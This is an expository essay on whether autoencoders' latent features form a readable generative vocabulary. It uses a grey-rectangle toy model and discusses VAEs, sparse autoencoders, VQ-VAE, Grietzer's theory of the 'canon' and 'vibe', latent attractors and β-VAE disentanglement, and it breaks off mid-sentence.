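# Do an autoencoder's learned features form a readable vocabulary for what it can generate?

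## What an autoencoder learns and what would count as a vocabulary

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input to its output through a compressed internal description. The encoder, E, turns an object x into a list of numbers, the code z = E(x), and the decoder, D, turns a code back into an object. Copying would be trivial if the code could hold everything, so designers restrict it, most simply by giving it far fewer numbers than the object has. This restriction is called the bottleneck. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016, *Deep Learning*, chapter *Autoencoders*) explain that a network that cannot copy everything has to preserve some aspects of the data better than others, and so often learns something useful about the data. Researchers long used autoencoders mainly to shrink data and to find features for other tasks. According to Dieleman (2025), in *Generative modelling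 in latent space*, most current generators of images, sound and video also contain an autoencoder. In these generators, a second network produces new codes, and the decoder turns them into pictures or sound.

Each entry of the code is a latent feature. If a decoder can produce many different objects from a few of these features, they might be treated as a vocabulary, much as the literary theorist Peli Grietzer treats them as structural predicates. A generative vocabulary is a limited list of features from which one can build every object in some set. For an autoencoder, that set is the decoder range, meaning all the objects the decoder can output.

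Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make the copies close to the originals. The usual measure is the squared error ‖x − D(E(x))‖², the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in the original and those in the reconstruction. Training lowers the average of this error over the data. Researchers often report it as explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the error from always outputting the average object. A perfect copy scores 1, and the average object scores 0. The error depends only on how well the decoder rebuilds x, so the entries of z don't have to make sense to a person.

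### A toy model: grey rectangles

A black image of 64 × 64 pixels with one grey rectangle in the top left corner has 4,096 pixel values. Three numbers determine all of them: the width w and the height h, which are whole numbers from 1 to 64, and the brightness b, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9. An ideal encoder computes these three numbers from the image. An ideal decoder gives the pixel in column i and row j the value b if i ≤ w and j ≤ h, and 0 otherwise. The reconstruction error is then zero for every such rectangle.

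Suppose the rectangle is 20 pixels wide and 10 high, with brightness 0.5. If the decoder paints it one pixel too wide, ten pixels are off by 0.5 each and the squared error is 2.5. If the decoder gets the shape right but paints it at 0.6, 200 pixels are off by 0.1 each and the squared error is 2.0. The two errors are about the same size, however different the mistakes look to a viewer. Dieleman explains that squared error alone tends to give blurry copies of photographs, because fine texture makes up only a small part of the total signal. Designers of image autoencoders therefore add other losses that track perceived quality more closely.

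The ideal encoder and decoder are hand-made. A network trained on rectangles receives pixels without the labels "width", "height" and "brightness", so it may well encode each rectangle as three other numbers.

### Four kinds of autoencoder

A plain autoencoder has only a bottleneck and a reconstruction loss. If its decoder is linear, so that every output is a weighted sum of fixed images, training on squared error leads it to the same subspace as principal component analysis, the standard statistical method for finding the few directions along which data vary most. A linear decoder suits rectangles badly because none of the 4,096 possible shapes is a weighted sum of the others, so it would need 4,096 fixed images to produce them all. Three numbers suffice only because the ideal decoder is non-linear, and the decoder then holds much of the information about rectangles instead of the code.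 Goodfellow and colleagues describe an extreme version of this in a thought experiment. With a powerful enough encoder and decoder, the code could be a single number, i for the i-th training example, and the decoder could work as a look-up table. They add that this does not occur in practice, but it shows that a tiny code and perfect copies of the training data guarantee very little.

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which the code is noisy. For each object, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for every entry of the code, and the decoder receives μ + σε, where ε is a random draw from a bell curve. The loss also includes a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from a fixed prior, usually a bell curve centred on zero. An entry that ignores the object can match the prior and add no penalty,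 so encoding information about the object lowers the loss only if it improves the copy enough to outweigh the penalty. If the noise sometimes moves the code for a rectangle of width 20 to where the code for width 21 should be, the copying error is smallest when the decoder outputs similar rectangles at both places. One can also generate a new object by drawing a code at random from the prior and decoding it.

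The name "VAE" has since come to be used more loosely. Dieleman points out that designers of the "VAEs" in today's image generators usually scale the penalty down by several orders of magnitude, so it does little more than limit the size of the numbers. The codes are also large. In his worked example, an encoder turns a 256 × 256 colour image into a 32 × 32 grid with 8 numbers at each position, or 8,192 numbers in total, 24 times fewer than in the image. He thinks of such codes as "advanced pixels". Plotted in colour, they look like a small, noisy copy of the picture, and one can recognise the animal only as one would in a thumbnail.

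A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually has more entries in its code than the object has numbers, but it limits how many can be active at once. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep the k largest entries and set the rest to zero. The decoder is linear, so each entry zᵢ has a fixed direction dᵢ and the reconstruction is c + Σ zᵢdᵢ, where c is a constant. A latent feature in an SAE is an entry together with the direction it adds. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained has 16 million latent features, about 7% of them dead, meaning they did not activate once in 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). An SAE can activate few features at a time and still have a long list of them. For the rectangles, for example, an SAE could copy every image perfectly with 4,096 features, one per shape, by activating a single feature for each image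 and using its strength for the brightness. Gao and colleagues note more generally that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature could reconstruct everything and still be "completely structure-less".

The entries of a code can also be symbols from a finite list. The best-known model of this type is the VQ-VAE, introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017). Its encoder produces a set of vectors, and the model replaces each with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. In one experiment, a 128 × 128 colour image became a 32 × 32 grid of symbols from a list of 512. This reduced the number of bits more than 40-fold, and the reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals. The grid resembles a text of 1,024 characters, but, as *Neural Language of Thought Models* (2024) objects, each symbol covers a local patch, whereas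 we would want words for properties of whole objects, such as shape and colour. A patch code for the rectangles would have symbols for "grey" and "right-hand edge", and a reader would have to work out the width from the positions of the edge symbols.

Results for speech were better. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a model without phoneme labels, then matched each of its 128 learned symbols to the phoneme that most often went with it. The match was right 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for random codes. The symbols evidently carry a lot of phonetic information, but reading them as a phonetic alphabet would give the wrong phoneme about half the time.

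### What the objects are

The object x can be anything that can be written as numbers, such as an image, a stretch of sound or a sentence. It can also be the internal state of another network. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on activations of GPT-4, the intermediate values the model computes between input and output, taken from a layer about five sixths of the way through. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the same method to a vision transformer, a network that processes images. The decoder of such an SAE outputs an activation vector. In a language model, the remaining layers then turn that vector into probabilities for the next token, from which the text is produced. So a readable account of the activations does not yet explain the text or image that the network outputs.

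When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their SAE's reconstructions, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The SAE evidently failed to reconstruct some information that matters for predicting text.

Readers can misinterpret even the part that an SAE does rebuild. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe each feature twice, once by the inputs that activate it and once by the words that become more likely when they amplify it. They illustrate the difference with a feature that responds to "cat" and "kitten" but promotes "cute" and "lovely". Among features with reliable descriptions of both kinds, the two descriptions were not equivalent for 70.7%. That figure depends on how strictly one reads "equivalent", and language models did much of the scoring. Still, we cannot assume that a label based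 only on activating inputs describes what the feature contributes to the output.

### Five requirements

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, keep apart several things that people tend to run together when they call an SAE successful. Recovering the structure behind the data is one, and finding features that people can describe is another; a description may also fail to match the computation that the model really performs, or the features may be of no practical use. These outcomes can agree, but nothing in their definitions makes them agree. The idea of a readable generative vocabulary needs similar treatment. It contains at least five requirements:

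1. The list of features is small.
2. Every output can be built from the list.
3. The features combine in a lawful way.
4. Training fixes which features they are.
5. People can read them.

The hand-made code (w, h, b) does well on size, coverage, combination and readability. Small changes can make it fail one requirement while still meeting others.

The first requirement for a vocabulary is that it be small relative to what it can generate. The SAE with one feature per shape fails this requirement, although each feature has a clear name, such as "20 by 10", because it needs 4,096 features for 4,096 shapes. An English dictionary has more entries than that, but the number of entries matters only in comparison with what they can generate. Width and height, with 64 values each, yield the same 4,096 shapes from two features.

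The full set of features covers everything the decoder can generate, because the decoder's range is defined as the set of outputs it produces from all possible codes. Coverage is no longer guaranteed if the list is shortened, for instance to the features that people have named. Suppose brightness is unnamed, so the decoder has only w and h to work from. It then minimizes squared error by drawing every rectangle at the average brightness, 0.5. If all widths, heights and brightnesses are equally likely, the explained variance is still about 0.72, even though the two features can produce rectangles in only one shade of grey.

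Features combine lawfully when a short rule gives the output for any combination of values, including combinations nobody has tried. The usual check is a latent traversal, which means changing one latent feature while holding the rest fixed and watching the output. In the hand-made code, raising b brightens the rectangle whatever its shape. Suppose b is replaced with a number that equals b when the width is even and 1 − b when it is odd. The code is as small as before, and the copies are still perfect, but raising the new number brightens a rectangle of width 20 and darkens one of width 21. The code has lost its disentanglement, the property that each latent feature tracks one factor by which the data vary. The output still follows a rule with two cases, so lawfulness comes in degrees; with enough cases, a rule turns into a look-up table. Trained models could also have features whose effects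 depend on other features. Van den Oord and colleagues remark that their encoder and decoder could make the meaning of a symbol depend on the symbols before it.

The requirement on training is called identifiability, which means that the data and the training method fix the features up to harmless changes such as reordering. Area, width-to-height ratio and brightness rebuild every rectangle as well as width, height and brightness do, and squared error doesn't favor either list. The data can also leave features undetermined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that if two true features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, a network trained only on squares would have no basis for separating width from height. Recovery of the true features also depends on the autoencoder's settings. Lamsiyah and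 colleagues report an experiment on artificial data made from 128 known features, in which an SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 at a time and 23.4% when it could use 50.

A vocabulary doesn't seem to need identifiability if the claim is only that some readable list of features exists, since a list people can use is still useful even if another would have served equally well. The stronger claim, that the features are the structure of the data, does need it. Without identifiability, two training runs could return two different structures, and we would have no reason to prefer either.

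A reasonable test of whether a code is readable is whether a person can predict what the object will look like from the code, and what the code will be from the object. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise treat a feature's description as a hypothesis to be checked against new examples and near misses. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defines an interpretable feature more narrowly, as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Width and brightness come in degrees and fit that definition awkwardly, so the prediction test suits a generative vocabulary better.

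A code that uses a single number can cover every rectangle and still fail the test outright. In one such code, the 4,096 shapes are listed in random order, the whole part of the number picks a shape, and the decimal part sets its brightness. No list of features could be shorter, but 1207.5 might be a thin sliver and 1208.5 a nearly full square. Someone who had memorized the first 4,095 shapes could work out the last only by elimination.

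## The claim that the features are a list of building instructions

The idea that an autoencoder's features are a generative vocabulary comes from literary theory. In *Théorie de la « vibe »* (2017), the French translation of an essay he wrote in English, Grietzer uses the autoencoder to explain what readers notice when the people, things and events in a book seem to belong together, a quality he calls a "vibe" or a style. His Harvard dissertation, *Ambient Meaning* (2018), draws on deep learning and information theory to defend the old romantic thesis that a work of literature can convey an understanding of the world too complex to put into words. Several of his claims are exact enough to check.

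He has in mind a plain autoencoder, and he admits in a note that deep learning researchers already considered this type old-fashioned in 2017.

### One list, two readings

According to Grietzer, the features of a trained autoencoder work much like a list of predicates, each with a blank beside it for a word such as "not", "somewhat", "solidly" or "extremely". In his numerical version, each predicate takes a real number from 0 ("not at all") to 9 ("extremely"). The list is the same for every object, and only the numbers change. *Imitation is the Highest Form of Interpretation*, a mathematician's account of the theory, gives an example with three features, in which a code might mean not at all red, neutral in brightness and extremely goth.

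The predicates are descriptive for the encoder and imperative for the decoder. There are far more possible images than codes, so the encoder gives many images the same code, which is a summary that fits all of them. The decoder turns each code into exactly one output, so Grietzer compares the code to the DNA of a specific object, and its entries to techniques that a builder applies more or less intensely. For example, the code (20, 10, 0.5) for a grey rectangle describes a clean rectangle of that size and, if the encoder ignores specks, the same rectangle with a few stray specks. As an instruction, the code means "fill the first 20 columns of the first 10 rows with grey 0.5", which always produces the clean rectangle.

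One can take the instructions literally in a sparse autoencoder, since each entry adds its own fixed direction regardless of the other entries. In a non-linear decoder, an entry need not correspond to a single technique. For example, raising the width of a rectangle by one adds 10 pixels if the rectangle is 10 high and 40 if it is 40 high. That rule is easy to learn, but squared error equally permits an entry that brightens rectangles of even width and darkens those of odd width, and "somewhat" and "extremely" have no constant meaning for such an entry. Grietzer's scale from 0 to 9 assumes that more of a feature always means more of the same thing. He gives no reason to expect such features in a trained network, though the rest of his argument mostly doesn't depend on them.

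### Individually complex, collectively simple

Most objects lose something when an autoencoder copies them. Grietzer describes the difference between object and copy as the excess of material reality over the system the autoencoder has learned. The canon is his name for the set of inputs x that the autoencoder copies exactly, so that D(E(x)) = x.

The canon of an autoencoder trained on real faces or real city maps will hardly ever include a real face or map. Its objects are idealized, and Grietzer argues that if training went well, together they form a simplified version of the real domain. One of his literary examples is Kafka. Everything in Kafka's fictional world follows the same rules of construction, but that world can still produce a surprisingly good likeness of going to the bank or being questioned by the police. Readers who notice this likeness begin to see something Kafkaesque in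 the real bank.

The claim that all the objects in a canon fit one limited generative vocabulary depends on the word "limited". Grietzer concedes that every set of objects fits some logically possible vocabulary, because there are infinitely many such vocabularies. A set made up of a shoe, a sonata and a tax return, for example, fits a vocabulary with one word for each object. Fitting a vocabulary therefore tells us something about the objects only if the vocabulary is small.

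Grietzer's model of smallness is the "64k intro", a genre from the computer art scene of the late twentieth century. These programs produce a rich animated world from at most 64 kilobytes, about a thousandth of what such a world would normally take up. They can be this small because the same few patterns recur at every scale, from the architecture down to the textures. Grietzer says the objects in a canon are likewise "individually complex but collectively simple".

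The phrase has a mathematical meaning. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest description that fully specifies it in a given language. The language must be able to describe any computer program, which a decoder can't do, so Grietzer calls his looser version "Kolmogorov+". For someone who already has the decoder, an object in the canon has a short description, since its code is enough. The decoder must also be described, but only once for all the objects. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a set of notes on the subject, measures description length the same way for data compression in general. One fixed decoding program serves for every object, and the total length is the length of the program plus the length of the code.

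Suppose a decoder takes 1,000,000 bits to describe and shortens each object's description from 10,000 bits to 100. It saves 9,900 bits per object, so the total description, including the decoder, is shorter once there are at least 102 objects.

| Number of objects | Described one by one | Decoder plus codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 bits | 1,000,100 bits |
| 101 | 1,010,000 bits | 1,010,100 bits |
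| 102 | 1,020,000 bits | 1,010,200 bits |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 bits | 1,100,000 bits |

The calculation assumes that the code specifies each object exactly, as it does within the canon. Grietzer says that the objects of the real domain "roughly align" with the vocabulary of the canon, so an exact description of one also needs a correction. The size of the correction is a way to measure how rough the alignment is. If the correction takes 6,000 bits, the saving falls to 3,900 bits per object, and the decoder reduces the total number of bits only from the 257th object on. If the correction takes 9,900 bits or more, the decoder never reduces the total.

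Description length also offers some protection against arbitrary codes. The code that lists the 4,096 rectangle shapes in random order and picks one by number needs a decoder that contains the order, which takes about 43,000 bits. A decoder that works from width and height needs only a short rule. Requiring the shortest total description therefore rules out the look-up table, at least for small collections. It does little against milder scrambling, since replacing b with 1 − b at odd widths adds perhaps a line to the program. It also doesn't determine how the code is divided into features, because a hundred bits can equally well be ten features of ten bits or one feature of a hundred. Training on squared error doesn't shorten the decoder, so we can't assume that a trained network is near the shortest description. In sparse autoencoders, the directions of all the features also count towards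 the length of the decoder.

### A formula that nobody can read

This doesn't make the vocabulary readable, and Grietzer doesn't claim it does. He writes that one could share an autoencoder's formula by listing the network bit by bit, but that this would be a bad idea because the computations are mathematically intractable and "conceptually oblique". If grasping a vibe is anything like having a trained autoencoder, people who have grasped one can't pass it on as a formula. They can instead make a set of idealized objects that conform to it and let others pick it up from those. Grietzer expects the idea behind such a set to be essentially impossible to paraphrase.

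The predicates Grietzer does name show how far this is from a readable list. People call a predicament "Kafkaesque", a conversation "Pinteresque" or a puzzle "Borgesian", having learned each word from one writer's work, but each word stands for a vocabulary as a whole. Calling an experience "Kafkaesque" means that it would fit into Kafka's world, without specifying which techniques, at what strength, would build it there. Of the five requirements for a readable generative vocabulary, Grietzer claims a small list and full coverage of the canon, but he gives up on people being able to read the entries.

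He thinks readers instead acquire a sense of difference, and that grasping a style partly means being able to judge how far apart two objects are within it. He adds that all the distances between codes, taken together, logically determine the encoder. This is nearly right, but distances determine a code only up to rotations, reflections and shifts. For example, a code could describe a rectangle by (w + h)/√2 and (w − h)/√2 instead of by its width w and height h. A 20 by 10 rectangle and a 23 by 14 rectangle are 5 apart in both codes, and the distance between every other pair is also unchanged. Yet the features are now "large around the edge" and "wider than tall" instead of "wide" and "tall". A person could therefore judge similarity among the rectangles perfectly without knowing which predicates the network uses.

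### When the canon is smaller than the decoder range

Grietzer's argument needs the canon to be a rich set of objects. Every object in it lies in the decoder range, because x = D(E(x)) is what the decoder outputs for the code E(x). The reverse doesn't follow. An output D(z) belongs to the canon only if the encoder maps it to a code that produces the same output again. So the canon equals the decoder range only if

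D(E(D(z))) = D(z) for every z.

*Imitation is the Highest Form of Interpretation* assumes this. It describes the canon as the set of all copies the autoencoder could make, and says that copying an object close to the canon moves it to the nearest point of the canon.

Both statements are true of an ideal encoder, one that always finds the code with the smallest reconstruction error. Given the image D(z), it can choose z and get an error of zero, so it rebuilds the image perfectly. The hand-made rectangle code also rebuilds its own outputs perfectly. So does a linear autoencoder at its optimum, where the outputs form the subspace that principal component analysis finds. Its encoder and decoder together project an image perpendicularly onto that subspace, and a second pass changes nothing because the copy already lies in the subspace.

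Training doesn't guarantee an ideal encoder, and a small error in the encoder can remove almost everything from the canon. Consider an autoencoder with a single feature and the decoder D(z) = z·d, where d is a fixed image of length 1. The encoder measures how much of d the input contains, but its measurement is always 10% too low, so E(D(z)) = 0.9z. The decoder can still output every multiple of d. But the autoencoder copies z·d as 0.9z·d, which equals the original only if z = 0, so the canon contains only the blank image. If the data are multiples of d with an average of zero, the squared error is 1% of the variance, so the explained variance, the usual measure of an autoencoder's quality, is still an excellent 0.99.

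### Attractors in trained networks

One can look for the same effect in real networks by decoding and encoding repeatedly. In the example, each round multiplies the code by 0.9, so less than 1% of it is left after 44 rounds. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (Fumero, Moschella and colleagues, 2025) studies this process in general by repeatedly applying the map f(z) = E(D(z)) and looking for fixed points, where f(z) = z. A fixed point that draws in nearby codes is an attractor. The condition for this is that every eigenvalue of the derivative of f at that point is below 1 in absolute value, so that small deviations die out.

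Fumero and colleagues don't discuss Grietzer's canon, but their fixed points match it exactly. If z is a fixed point, then D(z) passes through the autoencoder unchanged, so it is in the canon. Conversely, if x is in the canon, then E(x) is a fixed point. The attractors correspond to the stable part of the canon, which repeated passes through the autoencoder can reach.

The number of attractors depends on how strongly f contracts, that is, how much it pulls codes together. If f shrinks the distance between every two codes by at least some fixed proportion, the Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one fixed point, as in the example with 0.9. If f contracts only in certain regions, each region can have its own attractor. In both cases the attractors are isolated, so a slightly different code is no longer a fixed point, and its output is outside the canon unless the decoder ignores the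 difference. *Imitation is the Highest Form of Interpretation* describes the canon as a continuous surface in the space of all images. A vocabulary of graded predicates requires that one can vary each feature a little and stay in the canon, which would be possible on such a surface but isn't around an isolated attractor.

Fumero and colleagues argue that ordinary training favours contraction near the data. Weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights), narrow bottlenecks and noise added to the inputs all encourage it. Networks also tend to contract before training. In *Randomly initialized autoencoders*, Berlyand, Sarapin and colleagues (2026) prove that a deep autoencoder with small enough random weights and no bias terms (constants added in each layer) almost certainly has a single stable fixed point, at zero, and that repeated copying takes every input there. If zero stands for black,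 the canon of such a network is one black image, and anything else in a canon has to arise in training.

Fumero and colleagues trained 30 convolutional autoencoders, a type suited to images, on three collections of small pictures: CIFAR (animals and vehicles), MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothes). The bottlenecks ranged from 2 to 512 numbers. The researchers started from the training images, applied f until the codes settled, and compared each decoded attractor with the most similar training image. At bottlenecks of 2 to 16, the attractors tended to resemble particular training images, and the networks copied new images less well. At wider bottlenecks, the attractors were more varied and resembled training images less, and the networks copied new images better.

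Fumero and colleagues call the behaviour at narrow bottlenecks memorization and attribute it to too much restriction rather than too much capacity. That label may be too strong, because they measured similarity by the angle between two images, and a blurred average of many sevens can also be close in angle to a particular seven. Blurred averages would fit Grietzer's account better, since they are idealizations of a sort, but they would still be a scattering of typical cases. He expects a short list of features to yield a canon that covers a whole domain in simplified form, and the networks with the shortest lists were the furthest from that.

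The set of attractors also grows as a network learns. Fumero and colleagues followed one MNIST autoencoder with a bottleneck of 128 through training, starting f from 5,000 training images, 5,000 test images and 5,000 random codes. At first every starting point led to the same attractor, much as in the theorem of Berlyand and colleagues. The number of attractors then rose, more slowly for random codes than for images. For training and test images, it levelled off when the test error did. This is one network on an easy dataset, and the count depends on a cut-off for treating two attractors as the same, but the result supports the idea that a better model has a richer set of attractors.

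Fumero and colleagues ran their largest test on the autoencoder inside Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. They drew 4,096 random codes, the same as the number of values in each code, and applied f repeatedly until each had reached an attractor. They then used the attractors as atoms, meaning building blocks to add together in weighted sums. They took 500 test images from each of six collections, which included medical and satellite images. For each image, a standard algorithm picked a limited number of atoms and weighted them to match the image's code as closely as possible, and the decoder turned the sum into a picture. They repeated the procedure with random atoms at right angles to one another, and the attractors gave lower errors on all six collections. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they show reconstructions that use only 5% of the atoms, or about 205.

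So the attractors carry information about real images, even though no images were used to find them. They are less impressive as a vocabulary. Random directions are a weak baseline because they contain no information about images, and a set of atoms fitted to real codes would have been harder to beat. The list has 4,096 entries, as many as the code it is supposed to simplify. People also can't read the entries. When Fumero and colleagues decoded the attractors, they saw geometric shapes and textures but no meaningful content.

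### Two looser definitions

The canon could be defined as the decoder range. The description-length argument would still hold, because the decoder and a code z together specify D(z), regardless of how the encoder would encode it. The vocabulary would also still be limited, since the decoder builds every object in the set from the same few features. But Grietzer also describes the canon as the objects that an autoencoder can conceive of whole, without simplification, and that description would no longer fit. In the example with 0.9, the decoder can produce the image 10·d, but the encoder gives it the code 9. The decoder range may also contain junk, because training shapes the decoder's output only for codes like those the encoder produces. Other codes might decode to something that looks nothing like a face or a map. One would have to exclude such codes to claim that the canon idealizes a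 real domain.

Another option is to admit every object that the autoencoder rebuilds with an error of at most ε. How much this helps depends on how one measures the error. The copy of z·d is off by 0.1 times the size of z, so a fixed tolerance admits only the faint outputs, those with z between −10ε and 10ε. As a proportion of the image, the error is always 10%, so a tolerance of 10% admits the whole decoder range and a tolerance of 9% admits only the blank image. For pictures stored in 256 levels of grey, a less arbitrary choice is to require that every pixel be off by less than half a level, because rounding then restores the original exactly and the code still specifies the object. With a larger tolerance, the description of an object needs correction bits again.

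A small tolerance may suit some networks better than exact fixed points do. Fumero and colleagues also ran 300 rounds of copying on two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, using decoders that other researchers had trained. The change in the output from one round to the next approached zero, so the copying looked perfect in the pictures, but the change in the code levelled off after about 150 rounds. They couldn't tell whether the codes had reached a whole region of attractors or were still contracting very slowly.

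### What a sample of the canon passes on

Grietzer also claims that a trained autoencoder and its canon are practically equivalent. He writes that one can quickly and easily compute either from the other, and that training on a small sample of the canon is enough to replicate the model accurately. His literary theory relies on this, because a book can show its readers only a sample of its world. *Imitation is the Highest Form of Interpretation* goes further and calls such a sample the most efficient way to pass on a worldview. Neither work reports an experiment.

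The claim is true of the optimal linear autoencoder. Suppose its decoder forms weighted sums of three fixed images. Any three of its possible outputs then determine the whole subspace of outputs, as long as none is a weighted sum of the others. The autoencoder copies any image outside the subspace as the nearest point within it, so those three outputs are enough to work out how it copies every image, without the training set. They don't identify the features, however, because any three such images from the subspace could serve as the decoder's fixed images.

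The claim fails for the autoencoder with E(D(z)) = 0.9z, because one with E(D(z)) = 0.5z has the same canon, and so does one built on a different image d. That canon contains only blank images, so a new network trained on it would learn to output blank images. Without the nearest-point rule, even a full canon doesn't determine how an autoencoder copies objects outside it. For example, two autoencoders can have the same straight line as their canon, but one moves outside points to the line at a right angle and the other moves them at a slant. They copy most objects differently, but samples from the canon can't show the difference.

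When the decoder is non-linear, a finite sample also leaves gaps. A new network trained on rectangles of widths 20 and 22 has to interpolate to 21, and its design and training determine whether it does so correctly. Fumero and colleagues found that autoencoders with a bottleneck of 128 memorized more when they had fewer training images, which is a bad sign for learning from small samples. But they used ordinary data, and canon images may be easier to learn from because they fit the original model's vocabulary exactly. A direct test would train one network on canon images and another on the same number of ordinary images, then compare how closely each matches the original model on new inputs. The Stable Diffusion result is only indirect support, since the researchers passed their sums of attractors through the original decoder and didn't train a new one.

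Grietzer has since put the connection more cautiously. The abstract of a later talk, in *Feelings of Structure in Life, Art, and Neural Nets*, describes it as a technical analogy between autoencoders and the way we experience the inner logic of a situation as a mood or tone. An analogy doesn't need strict equivalence, and a reader of Kafka, unlike an untrained network, can fill many of the gaps with what they already know about offices and police.

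### Vibe and style

James (2021) objects in *Is a vibe the same thing as a style?* to Grietzer's use of "vibe" and "style" as interchangeable terms. In James's view, a style or genre groups works by shared contents, such as the guitars, vocals and drums of rock songs, while a vibe groups them by how their elements line up. For example, "liminal space", a popular label for eerily empty places, covers an office hallway, a dead-end street, a loading dock and a hotel atrium at night. These places have few objects in common, but in all of them nothing moves and the objects draw attention to the emptiness. Spotify's "chill" playlists similarly range from country to jazz. James cites the anthropologist Nick Seaver, who has shown that recommendation algorithms represent items as vectors and compare how these align. From this, James concludes that algorithms perceive vibes, not styles.

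This fits recommendation algorithms better than autoencoders. A recommender only has to identify which songs go together, whereas an autoencoder has to rebuild each object, and its loss counts every wrong pixel, so it can't ignore contents. Grietzer's notion of style is also less about contents than James suggests, given the weight Grietzer puts on judging differences between objects. But the playlists do show an ambiguity in Grietzer's theory. "Chill" works like one predicate on the list. Setting it to "extremely" and varying the others gives chilled country, chilled jazz and so on. In Grietzer's theory, though, the vibe belongs to everything the whole list can build. If an autoencoder had an entry that worked like "chill", people could name it and use it, even if the formula as a whole remained as oblique as Grietzer says.

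## The claim that suitable training gives each feature a nameable meaning

Grietzer gives up on readable entries, but he is discussing a network trained only to copy its input. Two research programmes change the training so that people might be able to name each entry. Researchers working on disentanglement look for a short code in which each entry tracks one factor of the data, such as colour or size. Those working on sparse dictionaries allow a very long list of features but let only a few contribute to any one object. Neither group specifies in advance what the features should be.

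*Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) claimed that VAEs had learned "basic visual concepts" from raw pixels. Researchers usually test such claims on artificial pictures because they know the true factors behind them. A standard collection is Shapes3D, which *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) still uses. Its pictures vary in floor hue, wall hue and object hue (10 values each), scale (8), shape (4) and orientation (15). It has one picture for every combination, 480,000 in all. A perfectly disentangled code would describe them with six features that take a total of 57 values. Researchers train the network on the pictures alone and use the list of factors only to score the result.

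### The β-VAE objective

The best-known method is the β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2017. As *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) sets out, training maximizes the average over the data of

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here p(x|z) is the probability the decoder assigns to the original object x given the code z. If the errors follow a bell curve, raising this probability means lowering the squared error. The second term is the VAE's penalty, which measures how far the encoder's noisy code q(z|x) is from the prior p(z). An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a β-VAE usually has a higher value, such as 4.

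For a prior centred on zero with a spread of 1, the penalty is ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1), summed over the entries. An entry with μ = 0 and σ = 1 carries no information about the object and adds nothing to the penalty. Reducing its noise to σ = 0.1 raises its penalty to 1.8, and reducing it to 0.01 raises the penalty to 4.1, so each further decimal place of precision adds about 2.3. A β of 4 multiplies these penalties by four.

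This may help because a network with a tight information budget first encodes whichever factor most reduces the copying error. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) builds on this idea by starting with almost no budget and raising it during training. On coloured dSprites, a collection of simple shapes, the network learned separate entries for position, size, shape, rotation and colour. A growing budget might explain why a network learns the factors one after another, but not why each factor gets its own entry, since the network could also spread a factor over several entries.

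### Why independent noise favours some axes

A plain autoencoder has no preferred axes, because one can rotate its code and build the reverse rotation into the decoder without changing the reconstructions. A VAE's prior doesn't favor any axes either, because it is a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, trace the VAE's preference for certain axes to its encoder, which draws the noise for each entry of the code independently, mainly because that is easy to compute. The encoder can give one entry more noise than another, but it can't produce noise that is large along a diagonal and small across it.

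The grey rectangles show why this matters. Take a rectangle 40 pixels wide and 10 high, with brightness 0.5, and let the decoder blend the pixels at the edges so that fractional sizes are possible. An error of δ in the width changes 10 pixels by 0.5δ each, which gives a squared error of 2.5δ². The same error in the height affects 40 pixels and gives 10δ². So the average error from noise is

2.5σ_w² + 10σ_h²,

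ignoring the single pixel in the corner. When the noise is small, the penalty depends almost entirely on the product σ_w²σ_h². The encoder can therefore allow more noise in the width, where it does little harm, and use the saving to make the height more precise. With a spread of 0.2 pixels for the width and 0.1 for the height, the error is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

If the two entries are instead (w + h)/√2 and (w − h)/√2, an error in either one affects both width and height, and the average error is 6.25 times the sum of the two variances. Since both entries matter equally, the encoder gains nothing by giving them different variances. For the same penalty as before, each variance has to be 0.02, and the error is 0.25. Using width and height as the entries gives an error 20% lower. In a similar example with a linear decoder, Rolínek and colleagues find that rotating the code by 45° raises the error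 from 24.5 to 52.4 for the same penalty.

They also prove that, in general, the part of the copying error that comes from noise is lowest for a given penalty only when different entries change the output at right angles to one another. Width and height meet this condition because widening the rectangle adds a column of pixels and making it taller adds a row. Their sum and difference each affect both the row and the column, and meet the condition only if the rectangle is square. For a square, both codes give an error of 0.2 from noise, so noise does not push the network toward either one. The proof assumes that every entry is either precise or pure noise, which was a good approximation for over 90% of the training time in all their tests.

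Principal component analysis also finds directions at right angles, and in the linear case a VAE finds the same ones. These are the directions in which the pictures vary most, so they need not have nameable meanings. Rolínek and colleagues admit that favoring such directions doesn't directly encourage independent factors.

Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, makes the link to independent factors precise. He calls a code disentangled if the probability of an output splits into separate probabilities, one per entry. This holds if and only if the decoder meets two conditions. Different entries have to change the output at right angles, as before, and the size of each entry's effect mustn't depend on the other entries. Allen then shows that the best noise for an object has a covariance Σ that satisfies

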